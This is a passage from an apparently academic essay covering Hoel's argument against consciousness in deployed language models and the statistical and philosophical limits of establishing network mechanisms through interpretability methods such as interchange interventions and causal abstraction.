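Hoel applies the argument to language models. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer can reproduce a language model's input-output function as closely as desired, and a lookup table can reproduce that network's function. According to Hoel, a theory that implies the table is conscious could only be relying on its input-output function, which would make the theory trivial. A theory that implies the language model is conscious but the table is not would have to rely on a property the table lacks, such as depth.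 But their outputs are the same, so the theory would make conflicting predictions for systems with identical reports. Hoel concludes that no testable and informative theory could imply that a deployed language model is conscious, and therefore that no deployed language model is conscious.

The last step also assumes, as Hoel openly states, that a testable and informative theory of consciousness exists and that trivial theories are false. Without this assumption, the argument shows at most that science couldn't establish consciousness in a language model. Like the unfolding argument, Hoel's argument assumes that only behaviour counts as evidence, so anyone who rejects the unfolding argument's fourth premise can reject Hoel's argument too.

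Hoel has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't rule out human consciousness, and his answer is continual learning. A person changes with every experience, so a fixed table, which always gives the same answer to the same input, can't reproduce a person's behaviour. A deployed language model's weights don't change, and it takes account of a conversation only because each new input includes the earlier text. Hoel therefore proposes that consciousness requires continual learning, which would exclude deployed language models but not necessarily models during training.

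Block's machine is a problem for this proposal because it needs a record of the conversation so far to find the next line. If we put the list and the recorder in one box, the box receives only the latest remark, and its answer to the same remark can change as the conversation goes on. By Hoel's definition it is no longer static, although it still only searches a list. Hoel has a possible reply, since he regards continual learning as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and suggests that the relevant kind might exclude any separate memory that a system reads and writes. He would then have to explain why a separate memory matters to consciousness when it makes no difference to behaviour. Doerig and colleagues asked IIT's defenders the same question about feedback.

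## How can one establish how a network computes?

If two networks give the same outputs, testing those outputs cannot show how the networks differ inside. He and colleagues built an exact example from two networks of four units each. The units are either on or off and update together in steps. In the recurrent network, each unit reads the other three and should turn on when an odd number of them are on, but the units are noisy and get this right only 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. In the other network, a feedforward chain, the first unit takes a random state at each update, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly 69.7% of the time.

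An experimenter sets the input, unit 1, and two steps later reads the output from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain. In both networks the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, whatever the starting states of the other units. In the chain, this is the chance that two noisy copies are both right or both wrong. In the recurrent network, the output is a parity of units 2, 3 and 4 one step earlier. The starting state of unit 1 affects all three, while the starting states of the others affect two each and cancel, so the output depends only on the input and noise. The chain's reliability is set to produce the same amount of noise.

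The networks differ in integrated information, φ, which measures how much the least damaging cut between a system's parts weakens the causal links from one state to the next. Cutting the connections into the chain's first unit changes nothing, so φ is 0 for the chain, while it is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network. One cannot tell which network is in the box by setting the input and reading the output at this delay, however many trials one runs. This is a case of the unfolding argument, and He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network of this general kind has a feedforward counterpart at any chosen delay.

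Recording one unit inside the box distinguishes the two networks. After one step, unit 2 of the recurrent network gives the parity of units 1, 3 and 4, while unit 2 of the chain copies unit 1. If the sensor misreports one trial in ten, the reading of unit 2 matches unit 1 in 66% of trials on the chain. On the recurrent network, it matches in 74% of trials if units 3 and 4 start in the same state and 26% if they start in different states. If the box contains the recurrent network, the log odds in its favour therefore grow by an average of 0.172 per trial. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

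But recording only some of a network's units can be as uninformative as observing its behaviour. Consider a five-unit parity network in which three units are recorded and the other two are correct 70% and 90% of the time. If those two were instead correct 75% and 82% of the time, recordings of the first three would have the same statistics, however long they ran. This is because the unrecorded units affect the recorded ones only through the product of two numbers, each unit's fraction correct minus its fraction wrong, and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5 × 0.64. Intervening to set one of the unrecorded units, once per trial, is enough to distinguish the two cases.

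### What a claim about mechanism costs

He and colleagues turned these examples into a general theory. A claim about mechanism has the form "this quantity exceeds that threshold", where the quantity might be φ or the success rate of a group of attention heads. A test of the claim has error level α if the probability of ever accepting the claim when it is false is at most α, however long the experiment runs.

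The theory depends on one number, the information distance D*. When the true mechanism produces the data, a trial gives some average amount of evidence against each mechanism that would make the claim false. D* is this average for the mechanism that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments to make this average as large as possible.

If D* is zero, nobody can certify the claim. The reason is simplest when a falsifying mechanism produces exactly the same data as the true one. The test then asserts the claim equally often in both cases, and in the false case it may do so with probability at most α. If D* is positive, a test that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs on average at least

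log(1/α) / D*

trials. Tests exist that approach this minimum as α shrinks, even if the experimenter knows nothing about the mechanism beforehand.

The 17 trials above are enough only to choose between two known networks. To certify that a network is integrated, one must rule out every unintegrated mechanism, including some that resemble it much more closely than the chain does. For another four-unit network, He and colleagues needed about 53,000 observed updates to certify that φ was above 1.004 bits, even though they assumed the wiring was known.

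For attention heads, the calculation is short. Suppose the claim is that a given set of heads carries the answer in more than 90% of interchange interventions, which replace the heads' activity with their activity on another input. If the true success rate is μ, then

D* = μ ln(μ/0.9) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/0.1).

At an error level of 5%, log(1/α) is again about 3.0.

| True success rate | D* | Minimum average number of interventions |
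| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 0.051 | 58 |
| 95% | 0.017 | 179 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 0.0000056 | about 540,000 |

The claim is true in every row, but near the threshold, halving the gap quadruples the work needed to establish it. Across ten training runs of a small language model, the tests of He and colleagues typically needed 2.3 times the minimum.

Researchers usually estimate the success rates from a batch of prompts and accept the claim if any estimate exceeds the threshold. In experiments on six language models, this procedure accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. In these experiments, an estimate from 100 prompts has a standard error of three percentage points, and picking the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high by chance. The certified tests accepted none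 of these false claims in 3,600 attempts.

Showing that a quantity exceeds a threshold can take many trials even when its value is far from the threshold. To calculate φ, one chooses the cut that does the least damage per severed connection and then reports its total damage. In one of the four-unit networks, a cut through three connections does 0.267 bits of damage and a cut through ten does 0.889 bits, so both do about 0.089 bits per connection. A tiny change in one unit's reliability determines which cut is chosen, and φ jumps between 0.27 and 0.89. Establishing that φ is above 0.5 requires finding out which cut applies, and this can take millions of trials although neither value is near 0.5.

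### "Some set suffices" and "no smaller set suffices"

Saying that a circuit consists of exactly three heads means that some set of three heads suffices and that no smaller set does. These two claims need very different amounts of evidence, and one good example is enough to show the first. He and colleagues let a search propose sets and counted only the evidence that arrived after each proposal, so it didn't matter how the search had found them. Their largest case had up to 10²⁶ possible sets, but the amount of evidence needed depended on how early the search proposed a good one.

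In a half-billion-parameter model that recalled the capitals of countries, it took 100 interventions to certify that three attention heads were enough. Showing that no smaller set suffices means ruling out every single head and every pair. This took 800 interventions for the 336 single heads and about 114,000 for the 56,280 pairs, or about two per pair. Two failed interventions are often enough to rule out a pair, because a pair that worked at least 90% of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. Testing many pairs doesn't require a stricter error level, because if the claim that no pair suffices is false, some particular pair does suffice, and the test can go wrong only by ruling out that pair.

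Before testing seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers also registered claims that a given number of heads suffices and predicted how much effort it would take to certify each claim. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and the effort was within the predicted range for 89% of these. So for at least some claims about mechanism, one can predict how much effort it will take to gather the evidence. But knowing that three heads carry the answer at the last word doesn't show which algorithm produced it.

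### Many explanations for one small network

With full access to a small enough network, one can check every possible circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this for a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute exclusive or. They tested two common ways of explaining a network.

One way is to look for a circuit within the network and then interpret it. In one study of a network that computed exclusive or, researchers tested every possible circuit and found 85 that still computed it after they removed everything else. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate whose values fitted the unit's activity, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit.

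The other way starts with an algorithm and looks for its intermediate steps in the network, using interchange interventions to check each match. Méloux and colleagues tested only two algorithms this way. Both matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

A four-unit network shows how more than one circuit can pass:

G(a, b) = ½[ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1)] + ½[ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)]

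Each bracket is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise. If we count any output above ¼ as a 1, we can delete either bracket and the network still gets all four inputs right. The left bracket computes "at least one, but not both", and the right one computes "a without b, or b without a". Each passes as a complete explanation of G, although G uses both.

The large totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, and they count a circuit with one dispensable connection separately from the same circuit without it. But the two algorithms that matched really do differ, and the problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

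Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is some reason to hope that it is easier to establish how a network computes when it performs many tasks. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, and nobody can do a complete count for a language model.

### Universal approximation inside the instrument

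The interventions described so far replace the activity of whole units or heads. But a network may spread a variable over many units, so researchers often look for it in a different set of coordinates. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if researchers can choose any coordinates.

In one task, a network receives two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then whether these two results agree. To test whether a hidden layer contains the first result, one uses a reversible map to turn the layer's activity into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold that result. One then replaces the values of those coordinates with values from a run on another input, reverses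 the map and lets the rest of the network finish. If the output always matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap, the algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map may be any reversible function, this test is almost empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite.
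- Different inputs always produce different activity in every hidden layer.
- Every output can result from some activity in each layer.
- The network has enough units and layers to lay out the steps of the algorithm.

Under these conditions, the map can carry out the algorithm's steps even if the network never does. Each input produces different activity in the layer, so the map can in effect identify the input from that activity and encode the algorithm's intermediate results in the new coordinates. After the swap, the reversed map can produce activity that makes the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires.

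The condition on different inputs matters because no map can recover information that a layer has discarded. The parity network that counts ones has the same hidden activity for all inputs with the same number of ones. That activity does not determine whether the first five bits contain an odd number of ones, so an algorithm that uses this intermediate result cannot match the network. This makes some negative claims about mechanism safer than positive ones. Transformers with random weights almost never discard information in this way, at least if one ignores rounding.

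In practice the maps have to be learned, and Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks to learn them. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, as in the earlier comparison of training runs. The algorithm finds which name comes first in the second half of the sentence and answers with the other one. The learned maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random weights. For the pairs of objects, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network.

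Universal approximation therefore applies to the map as well. If the map is a sufficiently large neural network, it can approximate the algorithm itself, so a good match may show only what the map can compute. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues, like the 1989 theorem, proves only existence. It does not guarantee that anyone can learn a suitable map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. When the researchers tested a learned map on sentences with names it had not seen in training, its accuracy was low.

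### Which explanations should count?

Philosophers faced this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping between the system's states and the computation's states preserves the transitions. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recall the "triviality arguments" that convinced many philosophers that this condition is too weak, and ask which mappings should be allowed.

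Their example shows how even a simple mapping can hide the difference between two circuits. One circuit compares the first pair of bits, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. The other compares the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and copies it to the output. The second circuit has no separate step for the second pair, but a reversible map can recover that pair's result by comparing the first pair's result with the final answer. When interventions are translated to match this map, the two circuits agree exactly.

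A stricter rule, called constructive abstraction, gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of units, and the groups may not overlap. This rules out the translation above, because the missing result would have to share a variable with the first one. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues more generally that exact agreement under intervention does not determine where the network represents each variable. But the stricter rule can miss variables that are spread over many shared units. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, maps limited to whole units generally matched worst.

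Linear maps are a compromise, since they can rotate the coordinates but can't compute an exclusive or. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. This makes the linear result much better evidence about the model. Sutter and colleagues also find it intuitively convincing, but admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. There is also growing evidence that networks encode some features nonlinearly. Comparing hidden layers by similarity doesn't avoid the problem, since Braun and colleagues found that similarity between hidden layers need not match similarity in function.

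The experiments suggest two checks that don't depend on settling how networks encode information. The first is to apply the same kind of map to an untrained network. If it matches just as well there, the match is no evidence about what training produced. The second is to test the map on new kinds of input, such as new names. Geiger and colleagues likewise think generalisation and prediction are the most useful guides to which mappings to accept.

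Another reply is to require an explanation to predict the effects of more interventions, including interventions on the parts it leaves out. This works on G. If the input is (1, 1) and we replace the activity of the two units in the right-hand bracket with their activity on (0, 1), the output is ½, which counts as 1. An explanation that mentions only the left-hand bracket predicts 0, so it fails. Méloux and colleagues recommend moving in this direction. But faithfulness under intervention isn't enough without a limit on the map, because Sutter and colleagues found maps for untrained networks that passed their intervention tests.

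Choosing the simplest explanation does not always single one out. In the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, it still left more than one. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes, the network is a perfectly faithful description of itself, but not a useful one. Some preference for shorter accounts is therefore unavoidable, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. It also seems wrong to reject a completely different explanation because it needs one more unit than its rival.

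Perhaps we should accept several explanations. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions but posit different underlying entities. Likewise, someone who only wants to predict what G will output can use either of its circuits. But if someone tries to stop G from computing exclusive or by deleting the one circuit they know about, G will still compute it with the other.
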